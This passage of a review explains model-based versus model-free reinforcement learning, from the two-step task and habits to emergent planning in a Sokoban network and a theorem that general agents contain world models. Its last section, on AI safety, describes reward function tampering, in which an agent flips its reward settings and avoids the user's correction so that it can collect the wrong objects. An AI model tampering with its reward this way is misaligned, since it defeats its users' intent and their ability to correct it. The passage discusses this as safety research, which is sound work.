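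The cause is how the learner values the options before the trial begins. Call a first choice correct if it usually leads to the better screen. After a correct choice, the probability of a win with a common transition is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, and that of a win with a rare one is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. After an incorrect choice, both probabilities are 16%. So most wins with common transitions follow correct choices, and most wins with rare transitions follow incorrect ones. When the learner chooses correctly, it usually already values that option well above the other, so it is likely to repeat the choice anyway. Adding a term for correct choices to the statistical analysis removes the false sign of planning in this version.

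Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, likewise found that small changes to the task can make purely model-free agents produce the interaction.

Two other agents in the simulations by Akam and colleagues are harder to catch, because they describe the situation differently from the experimenter. The "reward-as-cue" agent treats the result of the last trial as part of its current state. It distinguishes four states (a win or a loss on the blue or the green screen) and learns values for left and right in each. It ends up with a fixed rule:

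| Last result | Next choice |
|---|---|
| win on blue | left |
| loss on blue | right |
| win on green | right |
| loss on green | left |

If this agent chooses left, reaches green by a rare transition and wins, it switches to right, as a planner would, but it never works out where right leads. Within each block of 50 trials, the rule gives the correct choice 80% of the time, so the agent wins about 61% of trials, slightly more than the simple learner. An observer can still distinguish it from a planner because its choices depend only on the last trial, while a planner's also depend on earlier ones.

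The "latent-state" agent remembers more, keeping an estimate of the probability that green is currently the better screen. If the estimate starts at 50%, one win on green raises it to 80%, and a second raises it to about 94%, allowing for a 2% chance that the screens have swapped in between. The agent usually chooses right if green is probably better and left otherwise. It earns about as much as the planner, and its choices depend on past trials in nearly the same way. Fitting both agents to the data could still distinguish them, but Akam and colleagues had ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials for each agent, whereas a person typically completes about 200 trials.

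The latent-state agent has no function that predicts the next screen from an action. Akam and colleagues therefore do not count it as model-based, but they acknowledge that its estimate of which screen is better is "a form of world model". They suggest that the distinction may be more of a spectrum than two categories. The reward-as-cue agent is a clearer case, since it uses ordinary model-free learning and stores only eight values for its first choice.

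Akam and colleagues think such strategies are unlikely in the original human experiments. The subjects knew the structure of the task in advance, and 200 trials gave them little time to discover a shortcut that they could notice only after the better screen had changed several times. Laboratory animals often train for much longer.

### Planners that look like mixtures

The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose a planner wrongly believes that the transitions keep changing, so it gives the latest one a lot of weight. It chooses left, reaches green by a rare transition and wins. With a learning rate of 0.8 for transitions, its estimated probability that left leads to green rises from 0.3 to 0.86. Left is then worth 0.14 × 0.5 + 0.86 × 0.75 = 0.715, compared with 0.675 for right, so the planner chooses left again.

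After a win with a common transition, the same planner values left at 0.735 and right at 0.575, a lead of 0.16 for left, compared with 0.04 after a rare transition. The hybrid agent also shows a positive effect of winning that shrinks after a rare transition, but the planner has no model-free part. When Akam and colleagues simulated planners that learned transitions quickly, the effect of winning was much larger than the interaction.

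In 2020 Feher da Silva and Hare examined whether such misunderstandings could explain the human results. When they gave people more detailed instructions, choices became mainly model-based, with little sign of simple model-free learning. They also showed that purely model-based agents with wrong ideas about the task can look like a mixture of the two types. A w of 0.39 may therefore partly measure how well people understood the task. The 2011 subjects had instructions and 50 practice trials, but they may still have used the wrong model.

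Akam and colleagues mention another way planning can look model-free. A person may plan with whole sequences of actions, such as "left, then the upper option". If that sequence leads to a reward after a rare transition, the person may repeat all of it, including the first choice. The standard analysis counts repeating the first choice in this case as evidence of model-free learning.

### Changed rewards and changed transitions

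The outcome devaluation test changes what a reward is worth but not how to get it. An agent with a successor representation, the table of expected future state visits described earlier, can pass this test without a transition model. A second test, which changes the transitions instead, is needed to distinguish this agent from a planner.

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (2024) describes a design with both tests. People first see two sequences of three pictures, each followed by a different reward. Call the sequences A–B–C, worth 10, and D–E–F, worth 1. In the second phase they see only the last two pictures of each sequence:

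- In reward revaluation the pictures stay in order but the rewards swap, so B–C is now worth 1 and E–F is worth 10.
- In transition revaluation the last pictures swap and keep their rewards, so B–F is worth 1 and E–C is worth 10.

Finally, people choose between A and D, which they have not seen since the first phase. The correct answer is D in both cases.

| Agent | After reward revaluation | After transition revaluation |
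|---|---|---|
| Model-free learner with cached values | A | A |
| Successor representation | D | A |
| Planner | D | D |

When the pictures swap, the successor table goes out of date, as it did when the factory machine got a stronger belt. Its rows still have A leading to C and D leading to F until the agent visits A and D again, so the agent still prefers A.

In two experiments in 2017, Momennejad and colleagues found that people adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed transitions. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* cites this as a result that shows people have the difficulty with changed transitions that the successor representation predicts. A planner that always updated its model correctly would do equally well in both conditions, and a simple model-free learner would fail both, so the difference is evidence that neither fully explains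 how people choose. It does not rule out a planner that finds changed transitions harder to learn or remember than changed rewards.

*Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) applies the same idea to latent learning, in which an animal explores a maze without reward and later uses what it learned to find food. Latent learning was once a standard argument for planning, but the paper models it with successor representations instead. More generally, *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (2017) points out that temporal-difference learning can produce some features of model-based choice if its input describes future states as well as the current one.

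### What a pattern of choices can rule out

The reward-as-cue agent is a small example of a general problem. In the version of the task with one option per screen, each trial can unfold in eight ways, given two choices, two screens and two results. If a planner uses only the last five trials, there are 8⁵ = 32,768 possible histories. A table with two values for each history could produce the same choices without looking ahead, so no record of choices from this task could rule it out.

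An experiment can still exclude narrower hypotheses. The corrected analysis can reject a learner that has one value for left and one for right and updates only the action it chose, but it can't reject every learner without a transition model, because the learner's state might include the last result or the last five. The subject's amount of training matters because a table with 65,536 values would take far more than 201 trials to fill. Planner-like behaviour is therefore better evidence of planning in a new subject than in an animal with months of practice.

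Experimenters can also make the shortcuts harder to learn. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021) used an animal version of the task in which the transitions sometimes reverse, so that left begins to lead mainly to green. A win on green then no longer means that right is the better choice. The fixed rules of the reward-as-cue agent and the two-state latent-state agent no longer work, while a planner only has to update its transition probabilities. An agent that tracks four hidden states, one for each combination of better screen and current transitions, could again use a fixed rule, but it would first have to discover those combinations, which Akam and colleagues consider substantially more complex.

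Failing a test doesn't show that a subject has no model. Collins and Cockburn (2020) write in *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning* that after devaluation, a planner must notice that its goal has changed, search its model for a way to reach the new goal, and act on the result. A rat that keeps pressing the lever may have a good model but have failed at one of these steps.

### Habits that do not depend on value

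The 2005 account treats habits as model-free reinforcement learning. *Habits without Values* (Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, 2019) argues for an older idea, that a habit forms because an animal repeats an action in the same situation, whether or not the action is rewarded. In this model, a habit contains only the strength of the link between a situation and an action, with no estimate of future reward, and every repetition strengthens that link.

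In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues simulate an agent with a habit of this type alongside a goal-directed system that learns values. Action A is rewarded half the time and action B never is. After 1,000 trials, the reward probabilities swap. The goal-directed system soon prefers B, but the habit favours A until the agent has chosen B consistently for a while. The habit can learn from choices that the goal-directed system made, so a useful action can become automatic without the habit system estimating its value.

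Outcome devaluation does not separate a value-free habit agent from a Q-learner, because neither responds to the new value of a food it doesn't receive. If the devalued pellets arrived after each press, the Q-learner would lower its value for pressing, while each press would strengthen the value-free habit until some other system stopped the behaviour.

Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, tested the idea more directly by varying how often people made a response separately from how much it was worth. Responses that people made more often during training later showed more habit strength. This kind of habit had little relation to measures of habit based on value. But repetition may not be the only cause. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* (2021) describes an experiment in which the recency of an event predicted people's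 responses better than its frequency. According to the editorial, however, recency is unlikely to explain the results of standard habit experiments, which usually hold it constant.

Miller and colleagues also use evidence from the brain to propose that both kinds of reinforcement learning belong to the goal-directed system and that habits belong to neither kind of learning. Damage to different brain regions can remove habitual or goal-directed behaviour separately, but signals of model-based and model-free value tend to appear in the same regions, as they did in the 2011 study. Most of these regions support goal-directed behaviour.

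### The dispute over two systems

Collins and Cockburn object to the division itself because they regard planning and model-free learning as combinations of smaller processes, some of which the two may share. For example, both need to assign a numerical value to a reward such as a slice of apple, and both need a rule for when to explore. If a drug or a distracting second task lowers w, it may have affected memory for transitions, the evaluation of rewards or the search for a plan, and describing people as "less model-based" doesn't identify which.

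They also point out that fitting every subject to a single scale gives misleading results for anyone who uses some other method. For example, a person who repeats a choice after a win and changes it after a loss needs to remember only the last trial, yet looks like a fast model-free learner. Some agents also use a model without planning. Such an agent may work out afterwards which hidden cause produced a reward, then make an ordinary model-free update to that cause's value.

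Collins and Cockburn share some of Miller's doubts about habits. Studies of individual differences have found that people who plan more in the two-step task also respond more to devaluation. Researchers have had much less success linking habits to model-free learning, and strong habits are difficult to produce in the laboratory.

Defenders of two systems can point to the damage studies, in which one form of control often took over when rats lost the other. This is hard to explain if a single process produces both. Daw and colleagues considered this evidence compatible with their finding of mixed signals, because separate systems can still exchange information while they learn. *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* also argues that habits and goals are separate but interacting systems, and cites direct tests in which habits did not depend on hidden goals. *Hierarchical Action Control* (2019)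 includes both kinds of control but argues that they cooperate, with one system carrying out actions and another evaluating them.

These replies support a division between habits and goals better than they support the claim that habits are model-free, because a value-free habit system would explain the damage studies equally well. The best evidence that the brain uses model-free learning comes from research on dopamine. As Collins and Cockburn recount, the firing of dopamine neurons resembles the prediction error of temporal-difference learning, and changing dopamine activity changes what animals learn. But recordings suggest that this error signal also contains some model-based information.

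Researchers still use the older classification. *Motivational control of habits* (2025), a preregistered brain-imaging study, describes habitual control as model-free and goal-directed control as model-based. *Cognitive arbitration between candidate dimensions of psychopathology* (2025) draws on five samples of people whose planning was measured with versions of the two-step task. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (2025) also uses the task, but with the aim of separating the processes involved in planning, which is closer to what Collins and Cockburn recommend.

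*Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a paper from October 2026, applies the distinction to therapy for autism and other developmental conditions. It makes three predictions about behaviour when a reward loses its appeal, for instance because a person had plenty of it before a session. Under goal-directed control, behaviour should change immediately. Under a successor representation, it should change immediately for familiar sequences of actions but not for recently altered ones. Under model-free control, it should change only after the person has experienced the devalued reward. A value-free habit would need a fourth prediction, because it could continue even after that experience.

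## Planning inside networks trained without a model

After model-free training, a network may react to familiar positions from habit, or it may compare possible futures before it acts. Researchers can test its behaviour, as they do with animals, but they can also read and change any number inside the network.

### A puzzle solver that does better after waiting

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) studied Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid with walls. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Each level had a 10 × 10 grid and four boxes, and the largest training set contained 900,000 levels.

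Their agent is a DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM), a recurrent network that carries memory from one step to the next. Each layer stores a list of numbers for every square of the grid and updates it using the neighbouring squares. The main version, DRC(3,3), has three layers and runs them three times before each move. The designers gave it no component that predicts the next screen and no search procedure. They trained it with an actor-critic method, which learns action probabilities and a value estimate from rewards.

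Guez and colleagues decided to judge planning by behaviour. In their view, an agent that plans should generalize to new situations, learn from relatively little data, and do better when it has more time to think. For the first test, they compared the agents on levels that they had not used in training:

| Network | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80% | 99% |
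| ResNet, a deep network without memory | 14% | 96% |
| I2A, built to simulate possible futures | 21% | 84% |
| ATreeC, built like a search tree | 1% | 57% |
| VIN, built like value iteration | 12% | 56% |

The networks with a planning algorithm built into their structure did worst. DRC(3,3) lost only 3.5% in performance on levels with up to seven boxes. When it trained on just 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels. For a smaller DRC with one layer and one run per move, the gap was 33.5 points.

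In the third test, Guez and colleagues made trained agents do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The puzzle did not change, but the DRC agents then solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty. A simpler recurrent network did not improve.

The waiting test is the most informative of the three, because any network well suited to grid puzzles might pass the other two, which measure generalization and learning speed. The extra steps bring no new information, so the improvement must come from further computation. That computation might be something simpler than planning, such as spreading information across the grid.

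*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) repeated the training and found that the benefit from waiting appeared within the first 70 million steps. The benefit then kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the network had learned to solve more of those without extra time.

### Reading the plan from the network

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of a DRC(3,3) they had trained for 250 million steps on 8 × 8 grids. By their definition, an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. The definition does not require a separate model of the environment.

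They guessed that the network might keep track of two facts about each square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto it
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it

Each fact has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct value depends on what the agent does later in the level, so it does not appear on the current screen.

Bush and colleagues looked for these facts with linear probes, simple classifiers that compute one weighted sum for each possible value. Each probe received the 32 numbers that a layer stores for a single square. It had only 160 weights, so it had little capacity to solve the puzzle by itself. Baseline probes received the original description of the board instead. The probes applied to the network scored far higher than the baseline probes for both facts and in all three layers. The score weights the five values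 equally, so a probe could not do well by always predicting "never", the most common value.

Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the input hardly improved the probes that read the network, although it helped the baseline considerably. The network therefore seems to store each square's part of the plan at that square.

The directions decoded across the whole board form connected paths from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues show examples in which the network extends several paths at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In others, it drops a short route that turns out to be blocked and finds a longer one. When the agent had to wait five steps, which gave its layers 15 extra runs, the decoded plan became steadily more accurate.

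A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also tried to change the plan. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, either for the agent or for a box. Normally the agent chose the short route. To make it choose the long one, they added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route and a direction pattern at the start of the long route. As a control, they added random patterns of similar size. The agent solved the level by the long route this often:

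| Layer changed | Agent's route | Agent's route, random patterns | Box's route | Box's route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The 200 levels of each type were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs, but the results are still strong evidence that the network uses the decoded directions to choose its route. The evidence that it evaluates routes is weaker because it comes mainly from examples. A network that kept extending paths until they connected, without evaluating them, might also abandon a blocked path.

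The plan and the benefit from waiting emerged together during training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The copies with more accurate plans also solved more additional levels after five steps of waiting. Both could have improved just because the network was improving overall, but the changed routes make that explanation less likely.

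*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reads the plan in a DRC(3,3) directly from individual channels, each one of the 32 numbers stored per square. This makes it less likely that the earlier probes, rather than the network, computed the plan.

DRC(3,3) is still model-free by the textbook definitions, because its training never estimates transition probabilities. The decoded plan also contains less than a full model. It includes where the boxes will go if the agent carries it out, but the probes did not test for a function that predicts the result of any action in any state.

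Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a ResNet and in an agent playing a simplified version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. They see a parallel in DeepSeek-R1, a language model that was trained mainly by reinforcement learning and corrects itself while it reasons. However, they note that most research on emergent reasoning has relied on behavioural evidence.

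### Networks that learn how to learn

Model-free training can also produce a network that contains a second learning algorithm. In *deep meta-reinforcement learning*, a recurrent network trains on many related tasks and receives its last action and reward as inputs. Its memory resets before each new task. After training, the network's weights stay fixed, so it can store what it learns about a new task only in its memory.

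In one experiment in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016), the agent made five choices among eleven options. One of the first ten options gave a reward of 5, and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh gave at most 1, but the exact amount revealed which option gave 5. The trained agent chose the eleventh option first and then the best option four times, for an average total reward of 20.55. An agent that tried the first ten options one by one until it found the best, and then kept choosing it, would average 11.

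Wang and colleagues then trained a network on a version of the two-step task, which psychologists use to distinguish planners from model-free learners. Each first choice led to its usual screen 75% of the time and to the other screen otherwise. One screen paid out 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the better screen changed at random between episodes. The training algorithm was model-free, but the trained network chose as a planner would. When a rare transition led to a win, it tended to switch to the other first choice.

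Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) turned this idea into a theory of the brain, in which dopamine slowly trains the prefrontal cortex to become a fast learning system of its own. In one of their simulations, the learning rate inside the trained network was orders of magnitude higher than the 0.00005 used to train it. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) lists planner-like behaviour on the two-step task among the findings the theory explains.

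The two-step result is weaker evidence of planning than the Sokoban interventions, and the 2016 paper mentions other possible interpretations. The transition probabilities never changed during training, so the network could have learned a fixed rule like that of the latent-state agent in the previous section.

*What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) gives another reason for caution. In two simple environments, each with only two possible tasks, an agent that could not implement a learning algorithm behaved much like the recurrent meta-learner.

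### Extracting a model from an agent's choices

These experiments show what particular networks learned. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that is good enough at a wide range of goals must have learned the transition probabilities of its environment, however it was trained.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities. It also assumes that the agent sees the state and can get from any state to any other. The factory machine from the first section meets these conditions.

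The agent receives a goal instead of rewards. A simple goal is to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step, or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, whose length is called its depth, and a larger goal can offer several sequences as alternatives. For every goal up to depth n, the agent has to satisfy

P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × the best possible P(success)

An agent with δ = 0 succeeds as often as the best possible agent, and one with δ = 0.5 succeeds at least half as often. The theorem also assumes that the agent never chooses actions at random.

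Suppose we want to know how likely a good machine is to wear down when it runs. We can give the agent a goal with two alternatives:

- Run the machine today. Later, run a good machine ten times, and have it wear down *at most* k times.
- Repair the machine today. Later, run a good machine ten times, and have it wear down *more than* k times.

The agent can repair the machine between trials, but it has no control over whether a run causes wear. Today's action therefore shows which alternative it is pursuing. With the true probability of ½, the chances are:

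| k | At most k | More than k | Best action today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17% | 83% | repair |
| 4 | 38% | 62% | repair |
| 5 | 62% | 38% | run |
| 6 | 83% | 17% | run |

As k increases, a perfect agent switches from repairing to running at k = 5. Dividing 5 by the ten trials gives an estimate of 0.5, which is correct. An agent with δ = 0.5 may choose the less likely alternative if it is at least half as likely as the other. This is possible at k = 4 and k = 5 but not at k = 3 or k = 6, so the agent first switches at 4, 5 or 6, and the estimate is between 0.4 and 0.6. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state gives the whole transition table.

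Richens and colleagues prove that the error of each estimate P̂ is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Ten trials correspond to a depth of 21, so for δ = 0.5 the error bound is 0.22. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01, the agent must handle goals with a depth of about 10,000. A perfect agent needs only 100 trials, or a depth of 201, because its switch is never more than one away from the expected number of successes. For any δ below 1, deep enough goals make the estimate as accurate as we like.

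The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If a transition has a probability of 0.1%, the error bound for δ = 0.5 and a depth of 21 is about 1.4 percentage points, or 14 times the probability. An agent can therefore satisfy the assumptions without having learned about rare accidents.

The theorem requires a minimum success rate on every goal, which real agents are unlikely to achieve. Richens and colleagues tested a weaker condition in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal depth, their agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee that the extracted models would be accurate. The models were still accurate on average, and their error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the goal depth the agents had learned to handle.

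A second theorem shows that the first does not apply to agents that look only one step ahead. If the goal is to have a worn machine tomorrow, running a good machine is better than repairing it, because a repair never causes wear. The agent would make the same choice whether a run caused wear 50% or 1% of the time, so its choices can show which action is more likely to succeed but put no limits on either probability. In the ten-trial goal, the agent also has to compare the probability of wear with a threshold, k, which we can vary.

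### What it means to contain a model

An agent could pass the ten-trial test with a list of 11 answers, "repair" for k from 0 to 4 and "run" for k from 5 to 10. We can infer the probability of ½ from where the answers switch, but the agent might never use it to predict anything. Similarly, we could calculate the reward for a repair from the finished Q-table in the first section, although the table did not list it.

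Richens and colleagues accept this limitation, saying that the theorem proves that a model is encoded in the agent's policy but not that the agent uses it to plan. Their result is still stronger than the "good regulator" theorem of 1970, which is often cited for the claim that every good controller must be a model of what it controls. They point out that the supposed model in that theorem can be a policy that takes the same action in every state. The extracted table, by contrast, has to predict how the real environment behaves.

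Part of the disagreement is about the word "model". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for predictive dynamics models, video generators, learned simulators, and systems that predict observations and actions together. Richens and colleagues require approximate transition probabilities, which excludes many of these, but they allow the agent to store the probabilities in any form.

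They also conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. This is right if "model-free" describes the information in the finished policy, but a model-free *algorithm* could still have trained that policy. The theorem doesn't show that learning a model explicitly would be easier or need less data.

The theorem limits how little memory such an agent can use. In an environment without structure to exploit, an agent that could handle goals of unlimited depth would have to store as much information as a full transition table, so it could not be model-free under the 2006 memory definition. An agent that only handled goals up to a fixed depth could store less, because very small probabilities would be indistinguishable from zero.

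A more practical objection is that few agents pursue so many goals. The usual reinforcement learning agent has one reward function. In the factory, the best policy stays the same if the probability of wear is 40% or 60% instead of 50%, so the policy alone doesn't reveal the probability.

The theorem doesn't apply to the Sokoban network either, for the same reason and because some pushes are irreversible, so the agent can't reach every state from every other. The theorem therefore did not predict what Bush and colleagues found in the network, and their findings are separate evidence.

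The goals in the proof are also complicated. Written out in full, the ten-trial goal lists all 1,024 possible orders of outcomes, and a 100-trial goal would list about 10³⁰. Richens and colleagues reply that their proof uses only a small subset of the goals up to depth n, and that other sets of tasks would probably work too.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) reduces the requirement further. It defines a goal's width as the number of different subgoals in it, and proves the result using only goals of width 2, though the agent still needs to handle deep goals. It also extends the theorem to agents that cannot see the full state, a case the 2025 paper left open.

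### Why AIQI is not a counterexample

The theorem may appear to contradict the proof that AIQI, the agent that predicts its own returns, can become nearly optimal without inferring a model of its environment. But the two results make different assumptions:

| | Theorem on general agents (2025) | AIQI |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | finite, visible state, every state reachable from every other | may depend on the whole history, mistakes may be permanent |
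| Aim | many goals, given as input | one reward signal |
| Performance | success probability within a factor of 1 − δ of the best | discounted value eventually within ε of the best |
| Actions | never random | occasionally random |
| Conclusion | the policy encodes the transition probabilities | the algorithm needs no explicit model |

The conclusions are compatible even if an agent meets both sets of assumptions. Suppose a designer includes a goal in each of AIQI's observations and rewards it for success. If AIQI became good enough at deep goals, its choices would reveal the transition probabilities. Its algorithm would still contain only predictions of returns, so it would remain model-free in Kim and Lee's sense.

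However, AIQI's guarantee does not ensure that it would become good at deep goals. A goal with 100 trials takes about 100 steps or more. With γ = 0.8, even the maximum reward on every later step would be worth only about 0.8¹⁰⁰, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, at the start. If ε is 0.1, AIQI could ignore the goal and still be as close to optimal as its theorem guarantees. A discount factor closer to 1 and a smaller ε would extend the guarantee to deeper goals.

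AIQI has a single fixed reward, so it doesn't receive the different goals that the extraction procedure needs. The theorem therefore can't be used to determine whether AIQI's return-predictors contain a hidden simulation. To find out, researchers would have to examine the predictors themselves, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban network.

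## What the label is taken to show about goals, intent and tampering

Some AI safety researchers worry that a very intelligent system will make long-term plans to achieve its goals, and will work against people if those goals are even slightly wrong. Rohin Shah calls this the Misspecified Goal argument in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*. The argument applies only to agents that pursue goals, so it would help to be able to tell from an agent's design whether it pursues goals.

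In *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, Adam Shimi considers whether an agent being model-based shows that it is goal-directed. Sutton and Barto's textbook compares model-based learning to goal-directed behaviour in animals and model-free learning to habits. Shimi asks whether "goal-directed" means the same thing there as it does for Shah.

### Two players with the same moves

Shah compares two tic-tac-toe players. One knows the rules and uses minimax, an algorithm that looks ahead to the end of the game and assumes the opponent always makes the best reply. The other has a table that lists a move for every position. Both play every game identically, but intuitively the minimax player is more goal-driven. Shimi sees the same contrast between model-based and model-free agents.

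The difference between the two players appears only when something changes. For Shah, an agent is goal-directed if we can predict its behaviour in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve some goal. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the minimax player uses the new rules and starts avoiding rows, while the other player still follows its old table and tries to complete them.

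Shimi points out that a fixed table is a poor stand-in for a model-free learner, because the learner would lose some games under the new rules and gradually change its moves. Habits also adapt, but more slowly than plans. Some of Shah's other examples of agents without goals, such as a robot that constantly twitches, don't resemble habits, because their behaviour never suited any environment.

In the discussion below the post, Shah agreed that model-based agents typically have goals but objected that powerful model-free agents usually do too. He named OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which play the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, and AlphaZero without its tree search. AlphaZero is an awkward example because its network is model-free when it plays without search, but was trained by a model-based algorithm, using the results of searches that relied on the real rules.

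Shah's other counterexample is an agent that gets through a maze by always keeping its right hand on the wall. It reaches the exit of any maze whose walls are all connected, yet it is hard to find a model in it. Shimi replied that an agent that had *learned* this rule would probably have inferred it from a model of mazes. But an agent could also learn the rule without such a model. If it sees only whether the way is open to its right, ahead and to its left, and can always turn back, there are 864 fixed rules it could follow. A learner could test every rule on a set of mazes and keep one that solves them all.

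In a maze with a free-standing block of walls, the right-hand agent may circle the block forever. We can therefore predict its behaviour from its goal in many new mazes, but not all. This fits Shah's view that goal-directedness is a continuous spectrum. He also agreed that a planner is less goal-directed if it doesn't update its model when the environment changes.

The inference from an agent's type to its goals works best if "model-based" means that the agent searches a model before it acts. Even then it works in only one direction, because planning is good evidence of a goal but agents can also pursue goals without planning. Under the 2006 memory definition, the inference fails in both directions, because a planner with a compact model counts as model-free. The textbook definitions also class the Sokoban network as model-free, although it forms plans. Under the psychologists' behavioural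 tests, the inference is almost true by definition, because psychologists call behaviour that passes them "goal-directed".

### Whether an agent that doesn't plan can intend anything

Some laws prohibit an action only when it is done for a certain purpose. Competition law, for example, often bans behaviour intended to drive other companies out of business. Such a law would be unenforceable against an algorithm that could not have intentions. Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that model-free agents can have intentions.

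Ashton and Franklin start from a definition by the legal philosopher R. A. Duff, under which a person intends an outcome if they want it, believe their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. Planning is not among these conditions. They suggest that an agent wants an outcome if its reward function directly rewards that outcome above others. If an action makes the outcome more likely, training raises the probability of that action, so the agent arguably acts on a belief about what the action does.

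Ashton and Franklin wonder whether this stretches "belief" too far, since a model-free agent cannot predict what its action will change. Duff's alternative test is whether the person would have considered the action a failure if the outcome had not occurred. Ashton and Franklin propose a similar test, based on disappointment, for agents with a value function, but don't develop it.

Suppose we apply this test to a Q-learner that has learned the correct values for the factory machine. When it repairs a worn machine, it expects a return of 15. If the machine stays worn, the agent still gets the reward of −1 for the repair, and its return is −1 + 0.8 × 15 = 11. That is 4 less than it expected, so by the test it intended to restore the machine, which seems right.

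Now suppose the agent runs a good machine and expects a total of 20. If the machine wears down, the total is 18, and if it stays good, the total is 22. By the test, the agent did not intend the wear, because 18 is less than it expected. But the same reasoning implies that the agent ran the machine in order to keep it good, when that outcome was only good luck. This is clearly wrong, because a repair would have kept the machine good for certain, while running it does so only half the time.

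Ashton's 2022 definition of intent avoids this mistake. Under it, an agent intended an outcome only if the outcome was its goal, it could have acted otherwise, and its action foreseeably caused the outcome. Running the machine makes the machine less likely to stay good, so the agent did not intend it to stay good. But checking this requires knowing the transition probabilities, which the Q-learner doesn't store.

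Ashton and Franklin reach a similar conclusion, that model-free agents may count as intentional only together with the environment that trained them. Oddly, this implies that two agents with identical policies can have different intentions. Suppose the factory's owner trains one agent to earn as much as possible, and a repair company trains another by rewarding it for each repair of a worn or broken machine. Both may learn the same policy of running the machine when it is good and repairing it otherwise. Courts also treat identical acts differently if the intentions differ, but they look for the intention in the person's mind at the time. If the designers keep only the finished policy, neither agent contains a record of what it was trained for.

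The paper's other argument compares model-free agents to people acting out of habit. Daniel Kahneman distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate reasoning (System 2). Ashton and Franklin liken a finished policy to System 1 because it reacts to each situation without deliberation. Philosophers such as Donald Davidson accept that people can act intentionally without deliberating first. But the paper relies on Markus Schlosser's account, which requires that the person either has a conscious intention when the action begins or consciously formed a relevant one earlier. Ashton and Franklin don't show that a Q-learner ever meets this condition. They also caution that many psychologists dispute the two-system theory.

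This comparison needs a definition based on how an agent acts, because the training method doesn't determine whether it deliberates. SimPLe, the Atari agent, trained inside a learned model and is model-based by most definitions, but its finished policy chooses actions without searching. The choice of definition matters less for the claim that intent depends on the training environment, since trained agents of both types have a reward function and a training history. A planner still meets Duff's definition more easily, because its model can contain a prediction about the outcome itself. AIQI predicts only returns, so at most it has beliefs about how much reward will follow, not about which events will produce it.

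Ashton and Franklin think a model is necessary for explaining an agent's actions and for enforcing a rule such as "do not lie". They discuss shields, which are separate programs that block actions that would break a rule. A shield often has its own model of the environment, so a model-free agent with a shield can follow rules about consequences that it cannot predict itself.

### Which reward function scores the future

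An agent that maximizes reward may have a reason to change the program that calculates it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call such a change reward function tampering. In their example, an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds there, but the reward program's settings are wrong, so it rewards rocks instead. Visiting the user corrects the settings. The agent can also step on two special tiles, each of which switches one setting between +1 and −1.

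Suppose the program starts with +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond, and the agent can reach two rocks and one diamond. Counting only the final position, its plans compare like this:

| Plan | Reward received | Score under present settings | Score the user intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the user, gather both rocks | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Visit the user, gather both rocks | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| Visit the user, gather the diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |
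| Switch the diamond setting, gather everything | 3 | 1 | −1 |

Everitt and colleagues' standard agent maximizes the reward it will receive, so it changes the diamond setting and gathers everything. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an agent that instead scores all the possible futures it simulates with its *present* reward function. This agent gains nothing from switching to a setting that gives more reward, because the switch doesn't affect the score.

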